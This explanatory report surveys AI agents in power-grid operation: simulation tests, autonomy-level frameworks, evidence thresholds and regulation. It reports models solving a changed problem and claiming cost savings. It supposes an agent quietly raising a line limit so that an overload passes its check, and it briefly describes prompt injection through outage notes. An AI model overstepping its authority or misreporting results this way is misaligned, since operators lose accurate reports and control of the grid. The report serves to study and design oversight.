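The solver does the calculations because a language model's text may violate physical limits. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed a separate check. If the check fails, the agent may retry a limited number of times. If the retries also fail, it must say that it has no valid answer.

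In AgentiGrid's simplest simulations, each call to the language model took 20 to 30 seconds, while the solver took about 0.02 seconds. Complete searches took between 12 seconds and nearly ten minutes. This is fast enough for planning but far too slow to replace a relay. A ten-minute search would use a third of the 30 minutes CAISO allows for correcting an "insecure operating state", in which the next failure could start a cascade.

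Research agents differ in what they may do with a proposed action. GAIA, a language model for power dispatch that Cheng and colleagues described in 2025, leaves the decision to dispatchers. Konjicija and Peleš class it as an adviser that analyses a grid model and makes suggestions. Grid-Agent, also from 2025, goes further. One of its agents plans changes to clear limit violations, and another tests them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the grid.

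| | GAIA | Grid-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it may do | Analyse the grid and suggest an action | Plan an action and carry it out in a simulator |
| What checks the action | The dispatcher | A validation agent |
| If the action is bad | The dispatcher can refuse it | The program can discard the changed copy |

Undoing an action is easy in a sandbox because the program can restore the saved copy. On a real grid, reversing an action may not undo its effects, as happened at Ernestinovo.

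Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent is ineffective unless it handles the whole loop, from interpreting a goal to carrying out the solution and learning from it. Genie is some evidence against this, because Khuhro reports that it cuts procedure searches from minutes to seconds without controlling any equipment. OATI has an interest in reporting success, but the benefit is plausible.

### What the simulated agents got wrong

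Konjicija and Peleš gave three tasks to four language models. The test grid was a synthetic network representing part of Illinois, with 200 buses and 246 lines and transformers.

| Task | Correct results | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cut costs by adjusting power stations' output | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found no saving, because the output was already economical | GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed which power stations were running, and reported savings of 36.9% and 34.9% |
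| Find the most critical line failures | All four identified a line to a nuclear plant whose loss would raise costs by 21.6% | Claude missed one failure that left no workable solution, and all four missed another |
| Test the grid against a set of wind forecasts | All four found that the grid could handle every forecast | Claude and DeepSeek named only one badly affected bus, although 15 were similarly affected |

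Each model attempted each task once, so the results are weak evidence of which is best. The researchers attribute some errors to the wording of the request, which listed cost before infeasibility. The agents gave cost priority, although an engineer would probably have known that infeasibility mattered more, because having no workable solution could mean a blackout.

The missed failures show a poor division of work between the agents and conventional software. Control-room contingency analysis tests every failure on its list, but the agents chose which failures to test and, the researchers suggest, did not look far enough down the list. Ordinary code could have run all 246 cases and left the language model to explain the results.

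In the paper's summary, "near-perfect reliability" means reaching a mathematical solution within 20 attempts. The two models that changed which stations were running also reached solutions, but to a different problem from the one they were given.

Repairing a fault is harder than finding it. Rojas and colleagues tested an agent that tried to clear violations caused by equipment failures. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations by 52.3%. In a control room, an operator would have to handle the other 22 cases, so the agent would need to flag them clearly and early enough for the operator to act.

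### Agents for transmission studies

RTE is developing agents for grid studies, in which engineers simulate equipment failures, future demand and possible remedies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes software that connects language models to pypowsybl, an open-source simulator that RTE uses. The software uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI programs to tools and data. It offers 34 tools, of which 16 inspect or change the modelled network and two handle security analysis. The agent works on the modelled network, so its mistakes do not directly affect real equipment.

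Picault and Goubet list seven requirements for such agents. Three of them concern authority:

- **Traceability.** The software must keep a record of how it reached each result. One tool exports a study as a Python script, which an engineer could rerun without the language model. This would expose an invented number, but not necessarily a badly chosen question.
- **Access rights.** The tools available should depend on the user's role. Operations staff, for example, should not be able to use the tools that let planners change the network's structure.
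- **Human oversight.** A planning agent proposes the steps of a study, and a person approves them before other agents carry them out. The agent asks again when the study enters a new round of actions, and critical actions need explicit approval.

The other requirements are that the agent can work with different tools, break a request into steps, keep track of the state of a study, and handle results too large for a language model to read at once. To shorten large results, the software filters out violations it classes as non-binding but keeps the details available on request. An engineer who reads only the agent's summary therefore relies on that filter too, and should be able to see what it removed.

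In preliminary tests, the agent completed an N-1 analysis on standard test networks and on full-size models of RTE's grid. Picault and Goubet have not yet published accuracy figures. They plan to test the tools alone, then how the agent uses them, and finally how useful the agent is to RTE staff. Testing how the agent uses the tools matters because an agent can complete every step of an N-1 analysis and still miss a dangerous failure, as the AgentiGrid tests showed.

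FERC's *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a presentation on the US energy regulator's website, proposes a similar division of work, in which existing simulators do the calculations and the agent does the routine work and logs every step.

### A safe result from an unsafe sequence

An agent that controlled real switches would have to keep the grid within its limits after every step. Zhang and colleagues predict that agents will propose switching sequences that break a limit partway through, even though the final state passes an N-1 check.

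Suppose a town uses 90 MW and four identical lines can supply it, each with a limit of 50 MW. The lines in service share the load equally, so lines 1 and 2, which are in service now, carry 45 MW each. An agent has to disconnect line 1 for maintenance and connect lines 3 and 4, which takes three switching actions.

| Sequence | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open 1, close 3, close 4 | Line 2 carries 90 MW | Two lines carry 45 MW each | Three lines carry 30 MW each |
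| Close 3, open 1, close 4 | Three lines carry 30 MW each | Two lines carry 45 MW each | Three lines carry 30 MW each |
| Close 3, close 4, open 1 | Three lines carry 30 MW each | Four lines carry 22.5 MW each | Three lines carry 30 MW each |

All three sequences end with lines 2, 3 and 4 in service. This final state meets the N-1 criterion, because if one line failed, the other two would carry 45 MW each. But a sequence that starts by opening line 1 loads line 2 to 180% of its limit. If line 2's relay trips before line 3 closes, the town loses power. Closing line 3 would then put the whole 90 MW on it, so the grid might never reach the planned final state.

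Opening line 1 in step 2 keeps every flow within its limit, but the failure of either remaining line would then put 90 MW on the other. Only the sequence that opens line 1 last meets the N-1 criterion after every step.

A checker therefore has to simulate the grid after each switching action, including the possible failures at that point. AgentiGrid can apply several commands to its copy before running the solver, so its check may cover only their combined result. That is reasonable for a planning study, but a control-room version would need to check the result of each command. Even then, a steady-state power-flow calculation would miss brief effects such as the surge when a transformer is energised. The program would also have to measure the real grid after each step and stop if the result differed from the prediction.

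### Relaxing a limit to find a solution

Sometimes no permitted action keeps the grid within all its limits. Suppose a line has a limit of 100 MW, but every permitted combination of power-station outputs would send at least 110 MW through it. The problem is infeasible, so the solver finds no solution. Operators might postpone maintenance, disconnect customers, ask a neighbouring operator for help or accept a temporary overload. Each choice imposes a burden or risk on someone, and only particular people or companies have the authority to make it.

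An agent could instead change the line's limit to 110 MW in its copy of the grid file. The solver would then find a solution, and the agent could report no violations. But the agent would have decided to overload the line, when it had authority only to choose power-station outputs within the existing limits. Calling the change an assumption would not give the agent that authority.

AgentiGrid has commands for changing line ratings and voltage limits, and it checks results against the changed values. This is useful in planning, where an engineer may want to test how the grid would perform with a stronger line. In a control room, the overload would pass the same check because 110 MW is within the new limit. Zhang and colleagues argue that a conventional learned controller cannot hide a violation this way because it cannot change the problem. An operator approving the agent's plan might also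 miss the violation unless the screen showed the original limit.

Relaxing a limit is sometimes acceptable. The Serbian line in the 2021 European split was allowed to exceed one of its limits for 20 minutes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people approve in advance which limits an agent may relax. For the line above, operators might let the agent propose 110 MW for up to 20 minutes, subject to a named operator's approval. For any other conflict, the agent would report that it had found no permitted solution and list the limits responsible, so the operator could see which decisions remained.

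### Enforcing limits outside the model

The AgentiGrid tests support the warning by Dai and colleagues that an instruction in a prompt does not enforce a limit. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were told to adjust power stations' output, but they changed which stations were running. They could do so because AgentiGrid accepts a command that turns generators on and off. If that command had been unavailable for the task, the models could not have used it, however they interpreted the request.

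A separate program should therefore hold the approved limits, which the agent can read but not change. It would reject any command outside the agent's permissions, then simulate each remaining step and check it against the original limits. Zhang and colleagues propose a scale of autonomy levels and an external veto on the problem an agent sets, rather than on its actions. Such a veto could reject the change from 100 to 110 MW before the solver ran. The veto is untested, but it addresses a weakness that AgentiGrid's design allows.

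External limits would also help against prompt injection, in which a language model mistakes text in a document for an instruction. Genie reads free-form notes attached to outage requests, and a note could contain such text. In an advisory system, the text could distort a review or hide a problem from staff. If an agent could also operate switches, the text might lead to a command, but a separate program could still block any command outside the approved limits.

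The limits must sometimes change, for example when hot weather reduces how much power a line can carry. The checking program should take such updates from the operator's rating system or from authorised staff, through a connection the agent cannot write to. If the agent could supply the new rating, it could enter one that is too high, and the program would then approve an action that overloads the line.

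## Proposals for deciding when a system may act alone

Even if a separate program enforces an agent's limits, people still have to decide how wide to set them and what would justify widening them. The published accounts of NSTAR's restoration loops and Jiangsu's voltage control include no threshold that the systems had to meet before moving to direct control. Several proposals from 2026 are meant to make this decision more systematic. The most detailed is A-CPES, a framework for agents in energy systems that Zhang and colleagues published in August. The paper is conceptual, with no field tests, and presents its warnings as predictions for others to check.

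### Levels of authority in A-CPES

Utilities normally authorise one action at a time, such as a step in a switching order or a relay setting. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does not suit an agent that receives a goal and chooses its own actions. They propose that people approve four things in advance: the kinds of problem the agent may work on, the limits it may relax, the path the grid may follow while the agent acts, and the amount of power or reserve the agent may commit to other parties. Each level of autonomy adds to what people have approved.

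| Level | What people authorise | Evidence for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | No agent | None |
| A1, read-only | Retrieving information from approved sources | Every item carries its source, and staff can replay the run |
| A2, advisory | Also advising on approved kinds of problem | Staff can explain why they accepted or refused the advice |
| A3, bounded orchestration | Also proposing to relax limits on an approved list, without carrying anything out | In rare conditions, the choice of limits to relax reflects their physical importance |
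| A4, bounded loop | Also acting within an approved envelope and making commitments up to a quota | The grid stays within limits at every step, and no commitments conflict |
| A5, supervised | All four kinds of authority | Staff have taken over successfully in drills across rare conditions |

The test for conflicting commitments covers a problem that checking each action separately could miss. Suppose one agent promises a 10 MW battery to the transmission operator as reserve, and another promises the same battery to a local company to relieve a line. Each promise is sound on its own, but if a power station trips while the line is overloaded, the operator and the company will together expect 20 MW from a battery that can supply only 10. Zhang and colleagues propose a ledger that ties each promise to one physical resource.

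The upper levels are less clear than the lower ones. People have already approved all four kinds of authority by A4, and the paper does not explain what more an agent may do at A5. The evidence for A4 is also hard to collect in live operation, because an A3 agent does not carry out its own plans. Engineers would have to get that evidence from a simulator, or from operators who carry out the agent's plans one step at a time.

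### Three criteria for placing the human decision

The levels describe how much authority an agent has. Zhang and colleagues use three criteria to decide where a person should be involved: how much information the decision needs from different parts of the system, how hard it would be to physically reverse an error, and how long a person has to react.

Their main example is intraday dispatch, in which staff revise the output of power stations every 15 minutes. The decision needs a lot of information, the next cycle can partly correct an error, and people have minutes to respond. They conclude that a person should approve the agent's work at checkpoints. Pure advice would be too slow, since someone would have to review every plan within the cycle. Letting the agent act alone within an envelope would go too far, because resolving a conflict between limits can involve another company's authority.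 They would let the agent act within an envelope for voltage control and battery scheduling. They exclude protection relays and the fastest frequency control from the agent's work, because those need behaviour that engineers can test exhaustively.

The criteria have no thresholds or weights, so two engineers could apply them to the same action and disagree. They also leave out how many people an error would affect. Opening the wrong switch might be easy to reverse but still cut off a hospital for ten minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises Singapore's guidance on AI agents, which calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions as well as irreversible ones. Unusual behaviour by the agent and boundaries that users have set also trigger approval under the guidance.

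### Setting autonomy like a relay

Zhang and colleagues want utilities to treat an agent's level of autonomy like a relay's settings, which engineers calculate for a particular grid, test, and recalculate when the equipment around the relay changes. The level would apply only to one tested combination of tools and memory. Engineers would have to validate it again whenever either changed, because the agent would then differ from the one they tested.

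This rule makes sense for tools. An agent that could only read outage requests is a different system once it can also change line ratings, even if the language model is the same. The paper's rule mentions only tools and memory, but a new version of the model should count as a change too, and so should a large change in the grid, as it does for load-shedding relays.

Memory is harder to handle, because the agent that Zhang and colleagues describe learns from every cycle. Taken literally, their rule would require a new validation every 15 minutes. A utility could avoid this by freezing the memory between validations and queuing new lessons for staff to review. This would also help with another problem Zhang and colleagues predict, that an agent's memory will gradually establish operating practices nobody approved, without setting off any alarm. For instance, an agent might learn that one dispatcher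 always accepts a certain overload and start relying on that in its plans.

At A4 and A5, the agent would also keep its authority only while staff could manage without it. The utility would periodically withdraw the agent and measure whether the staff on duty could take over within the time the task normally allows, because the agent's own performance figures would not show a loss of takeover skill.

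### Handing over the work in parts

Zhang and colleagues divide the agent's work into seven tasks: interpreting a goal, gathering information, framing the problem, running tools, carrying out the solution, negotiating with other parties, and remembering what worked. They argue that utilities must hand over all seven or gain little. An agent that cannot gather information is just a script that runs a solver on existing cases, and one that cannot carry out its solution leaves people to work out the switching sequence.

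The proposal allows people to approve or refuse what a complete agent produces, but its own levels include agents that do only some of the tasks. An A1 agent only retrieves information, and an A3 agent cannot act. If a partial agent were useless, a utility would have no reason to run either except as a trial.

The argument shows that leaving out a task has a drawback, but not that the other six are worthless without it. Genie already seems useful without operating anything, and a voltage controller does not need to negotiate with anyone. Leaving out memory could even make an agent easier to approve, because its behaviour would change less after testing.

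Others recommend dividing the work. POWER magazine's *Empowering the Grid* argues that AI for utilities "isn't all or nothing" and suggests starting on a model with no connection to the real grid. A contributor to T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI* assigns a level to each task:

- Level 0 is manual operation.
- Level 1 is advice, for example on which alarms matter.
- Level 2 requires approval and covers switching plans and crew dispatch.
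- Level 3 lets software act alone, with a human override, but only in fault-restoration scenarios that people have approved beforehand.
- Level 4 is full autonomy, which the author would forbid on any system connected to the high-voltage grid.

Both articles are opinion rather than evidence, though the T&D World scheme resembles what distribution companies already do with FLISR.

Software can enforce the division between what a system may do alone and what needs approval. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an agent for a transmission control room that may call only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. Any tool that changes something outside the agent needs an approval token. The token works once, for one user, one session, one tool and one exact set of inputs, so approval to open one switch cannot authorise opening another.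 *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) similarly proposes separate permissions for retrieving documents, running code and changing assumptions.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), which is not about energy, goes further in rejecting approval by goal. It proposes letting the agent plan freely but checking it before any action with an irreversible effect. The agent would first have to collect evidence from an outside system of record, much as a doctor's prescription may depend on a completed check for drug interactions. On a grid, closing a switch might require confirmation from the system that tracks work crews. However, a long series of small, reversible changes could push the grid towards trouble without triggering such a check. An envelope over the whole sequence, as in A-CPES, would cover that case.

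The claim that partial adoption fails is most convincing for fast, repetitive work. Intraday dispatch has 96 cycles a day. If a person needs ten minutes to check each plan, the checks take 16 hours a day, and the agent may have added work instead of removing it. A ten-minute check would hardly matter for a next-day outage review.

### What 3,000 clean recommendations prove

If a program makes n independent recommendations, each with probability p of being wrong, the chance that none is wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so after n recommendations without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

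A program that makes a recommendation every 15 minutes makes 3,000 in about 31 days. If all of them are right, the record supports an error rate below 0.1% under similar conditions. At 96 decisions a day, an error rate of 0.1% would still mean an error about every ten days, which could be tolerable for tap changes but unacceptable for switching. One error among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 0.16%, and the program would need about 4,700 recommendations in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 0.1%.

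Real records provide weaker evidence than this, partly because consecutive recommendations are not independent. The grid at 10:15 looks much like the grid at 10:00. If conditions change meaningfully only once an hour, 3,000 recommendations count as only about 750 independent ones, and the bound is 0.4%.

The estimated error rate also depends on how many errors operators catch. If they catch 60% of wrong recommendations, a month in which they find none supports an error rate below 0.17%. If they catch only 30%, that limit rises to 0.33%. A log of accepted advice can therefore look better as operators' checking gets worse. Engineers would need to review a random sample of the recommendations afterwards, including the accepted ones.

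The month of data is almost useless for judging how the system performs in emergencies. If the grid has one emergency a month and it lasts an hour, the record contains four emergency recommendations. Even if these were independent and all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 53%. Supporting a rate below 1% would take about 300 separate emergencies, or 25 years of data.

The calculation also works poorly for software that changes often. If a utility updates the model, tools or memory more often than every 31 days, no version will complete a 3,000-recommendation record. Zhang and colleagues reject accumulated running hours as evidence for promotion and ask for results from rare conditions instead, but do not say how many would be enough.

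### Simulation, replay and drills

Engineers can produce 300 emergencies in a simulator in far less than 25 years, but the resulting bound applies only to that simulator and the mix of emergencies chosen for it. At Ernestinovo, a simulator using the operators' grid model could not have shown the coupler's failure. Zhang and colleagues point out a problem specific to agents, which may choose their own simulation model as they work. An agent that picks a simplified model could pass a test it would have failed on a detailed one, so testers should choose the model themselves.

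Replaying past incidents tests a program on real problems, not ones that engineers had to imagine. Engineers could feed a program the Croatian measurements from noon on 8 January 2021 and see whether it warned about the coupler before 14:04. The result would depend on whether they gave it that day's grid model or a corrected one, and only that day's model would fairly test what the program could have done. Once the program chooses a different action from the operators, the recording cannot show how the grid would have responded, so a simulator has to supply the rest. If the program is a language model, the investigators' report may be in its training data, so it could give a correct answer by recalling the report.

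Drills test people and the handover. They can show that a shift team needs 12 minutes to regain control of a task that allows only 10, which simulations of the agent alone would not reveal. But a utility can hold only a few drills a year, and staff who expect one are more alert than they would be on an ordinary night. Drills also don't measure how often the agent is wrong.

Each method tests something the others miss, so a utility could reasonably require all of them before letting a system act alone: at least a month of live advice to test it in ordinary conditions, simulated emergencies chosen by an independent team, replays of as many relevant incidents as possible, and an unannounced drill. Even together, these would not establish a precise error rate for emergencies, so the operating envelope has to be small enough to limit the harm from a wrong action.

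### EPRI's SAFERai.power

Utilities could share the work of collecting this evidence. On 6 August 2026, EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power, a project to help them judge whether AI systems are ready for use. The planned products are a risk framework with autonomy levels and tiers of use cases, templates for evidence packages, and an open-source assessment tool. The founding members include NERC, PJM, Duke Energy, CenterPoint Energy, PG&E, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

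EPRI's *SAFERai.power* page names four kinds of autonomy: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. It says safeguards will strengthen as an AI system gains more access and the possible consequences grow. It does not define the boundaries between the four, assign grid tasks to them or give a test result that would justify moving from one to the next.

The plan for evidence would require a risk file for each important use, covering its purpose, data, limits, test results, human oversight and incidents, and the changes that require a new assessment. The software supplier and the utility would provide separate evidence, because a sound product can still be unsafe with the wrong permissions or untrained staff. The Fresno injury is a fair example of the second problem.

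So far EPRI has published a description of the project and a schedule. It plans to work on the risk file and autonomy guidance in the first six months, run pilot evaluations in the next six, and produce version 1.0 in months 13 to 18. If the schedule began with the announcement, version 1.0 is due in late 2027 or early 2028. The full toolkit is due in 2028. Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year, depending on their size, and EPRI says that paying more does not give a member more influence. Some members sell the technology that the framework will assess, so an open question is whether version 1.0 will contain tests that a product can fail.

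Idaho National Laboratory offers utilities a readiness framework called Cognito. Its *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) describes the approach as "consequence-driven", and utilities can apply Cognito to one use at a time, such as predictive maintenance or wildfire monitoring. The framework mainly addresses whether an organisation is ready to adopt AI, which is a broader question than when a program may operate a switch.

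### A list of controls and a choice of modes

The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), which Suhail Ahmad Rana posted in April 2026, takes a cybersecurity auditor's approach to the problem. It contains 111 controls in 11 areas of risk and links them to five existing frameworks, including NERC's cybersecurity standards, which it is meant to supplement. According to Rana's *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, no mandatory standard covers tampering with a model, drift in its performance or the influence of its output on operators.

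A long list of controls helps an auditor find what a utility has forgotten. It is less useful for choosing a level of autonomy, because a utility might satisfy most of the list and still lack the one piece of evidence that matters for a particular action. Rana's summary of the framework gives no rule for promoting a system to a higher level of autonomy. A later paper of his discusses "authority drift", the danger that software gradually gains more influence over operations than anyone decided to give it, which a periodic audit could catch.

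Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, sort the oversight of AI in infrastructure into four modes by the person's role. In the first, software acts without routine supervision where people are too slow, as in balancing a grid within milliseconds. In the second, a person supervises steady operation and can intervene. In the third, a person must approve high-consequence decisions, such as service restoration and reconfiguration, before the software carries them out. In the fourth, which applies in a crisis, people set the goals and limits within which software may work.

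They reason that AI copes with the kinds of variation found in its data, but crises bring surprises that the data do not contain. They admit that people also do badly in crises, when stress narrows their attention, but think people are better than AI at reframing a problem and weighing whose interests should come first. Like A-CPES, their argument is conceptual, and most of the paper's examples are inspection robots rather than grid controls.

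Restoration is too broad a category for all of it to require human approval, since large utilities already use FLISR to restore customers automatically. The requirement suits restarting a national grid much better. The crisis mode also works only if people set its limits beforehand. The Iberian collapse, for example, happened too fast for anyone to define new goals.

### When a system should lose its authority

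These proposals give more guidance on granting autonomy than on withdrawing it. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a rule for demotion. They require revalidation after a change in tools or memory, and they would demote an agent at A4 or A5 if staff cannot manage without it, but they do not specify which level it should drop to. EPRI has promised triggers for reassessment but has not yet published them. Rana lists drift as a concern but does not specify how much should return a system to advice. Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between modes but name no event that forces the switch. Singapore's trigger of unusual behaviour would apply while a system is running, but someone still has to define "unusual" for a voltage controller.

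The deployments suggest more concrete rules.

| Event | Immediate response | Condition for resuming autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The program breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance, or stops producing valid actions | The fallback takes over automatically | Staff find the cause and switch the program back on by hand |
| Someone changes the model, tools or memory | The new version only gives advice | It passes the original tests again |
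| Measurements fail, or the grid enters a state outside the tests | The program's envelope shrinks, or it only gives advice | Conditions return to the tested range |
| Staff fail a drill without the program | A person approves each important action, with extra staff on duty | The team passes a new drill |

The first row follows the Trane cooling trials. Requiring a person to restore the program's control is useful because a program that could restore it on its own might repeatedly lose and regain control.

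Counting errors is a slower trigger for withdrawing authority. A program with an approved error rate of 0.1% that makes 2,880 decisions in a 30-day month will average about three errors. If the utility withdraws the program's authority after seven errors in a month, a program that still meets the standard will lose it in about 3% of months, which is a reasonable false-alarm rate. But if the error rate doubles, the program will reach seven errors in only about one month out of three. For high-consequence actions, the utility should withdraw authority after one serious error.

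Returning a failed program to advisory operation can be unsafe. A voltage controller that acts every five minutes would flood operators with recommendations, probably when they are already dealing with other problems. Voltage control should instead return to fixed local regulators, with the program's advice available to engineers looking for the fault. Stopping a program halfway through a switching sequence could also leave one line supplying a whole town, so each step of an approved sequence needs a safe stopping point or a short, tested way to reach one.

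A failed drill is the hardest case, because withdrawing the agent at once would give the work to staff who have just shown they cannot do it alone. While they retrain, the utility would have to keep the agent running under closer supervision and operate the grid with wider safety margins.

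## Official rules and guidance on human authority

A-CPES, EPRI's project and the other proposals for granting autonomy have no legal force. Some official documents do, but most of what governments and regulators have published on AI in grid control is advice. The official documents also differ in the kind of human control they call for. A rule that a person must approve each action stops the software from acting until someone does, whereas a rule that a person must be able to intervene lets the software act first and helps only if someone notices a mistake in time.

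### NERC's white paper and its binding standards

NERC's November 2024 white paper describes three modes for AI in real-time operations: decision support, co-pilot and active control. These roughly match advisory operation, approval operation and bounded autonomous action. NERC says the operator should have the final input. The paper is guidance, so grid companies can depart from it without breaking a rule.

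In the first two modes, "final input" is easy to interpret because nothing happens until the operator decides. Under active control, it could mean that the operator has to approve every command, which would make active control no different from the co-pilot mode. It could also mean that the operator only needs the power to overrule the software. Many automatic restoration systems already allow this, though not always in the middle of a sequence. In Fresno, for example, the operator could not disable FLISR until it had finished.

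The plans of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, fit the first mode. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how machine learning would give operators real-time insights and recommendations to help them decide faster at critical moments.

Unlike the white paper, NERC's reliability standards are binding. They set duties for companies and staff and give operators the authority to shed load. One standard, PER-003, requires the people who run the grid in real time to hold a NERC certificate. NERC wrote the standards for people and conventional equipment, and they don't set a permitted level of autonomy for AI. If a program sends a bad command, the company is still responsible for any violation.

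Another standard, CIP-004, requires background checks and training for people with electronic access to important control systems. Some people in the industry have suggested rewriting it so that AI agents could have the same access as vetted staff. A contributor to Energy Central, a website for the power industry, opposes this, arguing that nobody can definitively audit a large language model or be sure that a problem in it is fixed. The contributor concludes that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the high-voltage grid, although staff could still use AI in their work.

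This is a good argument against giving an agent the broad access a human operator has, but it is less convincing against an agent whose every command must pass a separate check that auditors can test. Such an agent would need much narrower permissions than people receive under CIP-004.

NERC has since helped to found EPRI's SAFERai.power project.

### Joint guidance from the cyber-security agencies

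In December 2025 the US and Australian cyber-security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Seven other agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, joined them. The guidance is voluntary and covers critical infrastructure in general.

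The agencies' main recommendation on authority is to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, which is weaker than a ban. They give two reasons, safety and latency (the delay before a system responds). Latency makes more sense as a reason to leave the fastest tasks, such as protecting a power line, to conventional automation than as a reason to involve a person. AI may be too slow for those tasks, and people are usually slower still.

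A human in the loop does not always have to approve each action. For software that only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest using engineers' existing procedure for reviewing changes. They are more cautious about software that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI is changing the control logic, they suggest having a person step in at points triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the system's state. For instance, a voltage controller might adjust setpoints alone until two meters at the same substation differ by more than 2 kilovolts, and then wait for an operator.

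The guidance is stricter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The agencies worry that a model can produce a plausible but false answer. They use "safety" to refer to physical danger to people or property. A model that summarises outage requests would normally fall outside the warning, but one that decides whether to disconnect a feeder is harder to classify, because the disconnection might only inconvenience a row of shops or might cut power to someone who depends on a breathing machine at home. The guidance does not settle which of these counts as a safety decision.

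Another recommendation limits what AI can do, though it doesn't mention approval. The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no permanent connection back in. This protects the equipment if an attacker takes over the AI system, but it also makes closed-loop control from outside difficult, because commands need a way in. Google's cooling program, which sends instructions from the cloud, would need a controlled return channel to fit this design. A utility could instead run the program inside the control network, and the guidance advises asking vendors whether their products can work on site without a constant internet connection.

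The agencies recommend testing in stages. Engineers would begin on equipment built for testing, where a crude model of the plant allows quick trials, and then move to more realistic systems that include real hardware. The program would enter production only after sufficient testing on those systems, though the guidance does not define "sufficient". Testing would continue in production.

Operators should also set thresholds, such as a minimum performance or safety standard for the program's output, below which control returns to conventional automation or to people. Under the guidance, companies should add AI failures, and the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI, to their existing safety and emergency procedures. They should also preserve manual skills and train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings or a separate temperature sensor. Logs should identify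 the AI separately from human users so that investigators can tell who or what issued a command.

The agencies advise companies to negotiate contracts that require vendors to disclose any AI in a product and that specify when staff can switch AI features off. Vendors should also tell customers if they discover that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Without such terms, a utility might update a controller and acquire an AI feature that nobody had approved.

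The guidance is least specific about direct control. Both of its worked examples are about predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and in one, the program can read data from the control system but not change anything. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment. A utility could therefore follow all the advice and still have no suitable standard for certifying a program that opens breakers.

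### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, binds companies that supply AI systems in the EU and organisations that use them. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply, meaning a component that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property.

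The Act applies only to software that counts as AI. The relay at Ernestinovo does not count as AI, because people wrote the rule it follows. RTE's zone controllers may not count either, since they solve equations that engineers wrote. Other European rules require some automatic action, including under-frequency load shedding.

To see how the classification works, suppose a transmission company buys two machine-learning programs. One forecasts the next day's demand, and staff use the forecast to schedule power stations. The other monitors the lines and opens a breaker when it predicts that a line will overheat within seconds.

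| Question | Forecasting tool | Breaker controller |
|---|---|---|
| Does it perform a safety function? | No, it helps staff plan | Yes, it protects the line |
| What happens if it fails? | Staff can correct the schedule or use reserves | It could damage the line or cut off customers |
| Is it high-risk? | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Must a person approve each use? | No, though staff decide what to do with the forecast | No, but people must be able to oversee and stop it |

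Whether the forecasting tool is high-risk depends on how the company intends to use it. If engineers later linked the forecast to a program that automatically disconnected customers, the combined system could become high-risk. The company might then take on the legal duties of a supplier, because it had changed the tool's purpose.

A cautious company would treat the breaker controller as high-risk, although its classification is not clear-cut. An explanatory passage in the Act describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. This might seem to exclude a program that the grid could not run without, even though its failure would be worse. The Act's definition of a safety component has no such exception, and it carries more legal weight than the explanatory passage.

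Article 14 sets out the human oversight that a high-risk system needs. Suppliers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and degree of autonomy. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

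None of this requires an operator to approve each breaker operation. If the controller acts within five seconds, a stop button cannot prevent its first mistake. Oversight then mostly means deciding when to enable the controller, reviewing what it has done and preventing further actions. To stop in a safe state, the controller would also need a safe stopping point at each step of a switching sequence.

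These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as grid control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. Systems in service before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A utility that installed a breaker controller in November 2027 could therefore have lighter obligations than one that installed the same product a month later.

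### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a scale made for its own industry. Its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027, published as NUREG-2261, describes four levels above a plant with no AI:

- **Insight.** AI assists people with tasks that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control.
- **Collaboration.** AI makes recommendations that could affect these things, and a person checks the recommendations and carries them out.
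- **Operation.** AI makes decisions and acts under human supervision.
- **Full autonomy.** AI operates the plant without relying on human intervention.

The first two levels differ in the possible consequences of the advice. A person makes the decisions at both, but advice that could affect control of the reactor is at a higher level than advice on, say, office paperwork. Both would count as decision support under NERC's modes, which classify a program by its role. The NRC's approach is more useful for deciding how closely to examine a program that only gives advice.

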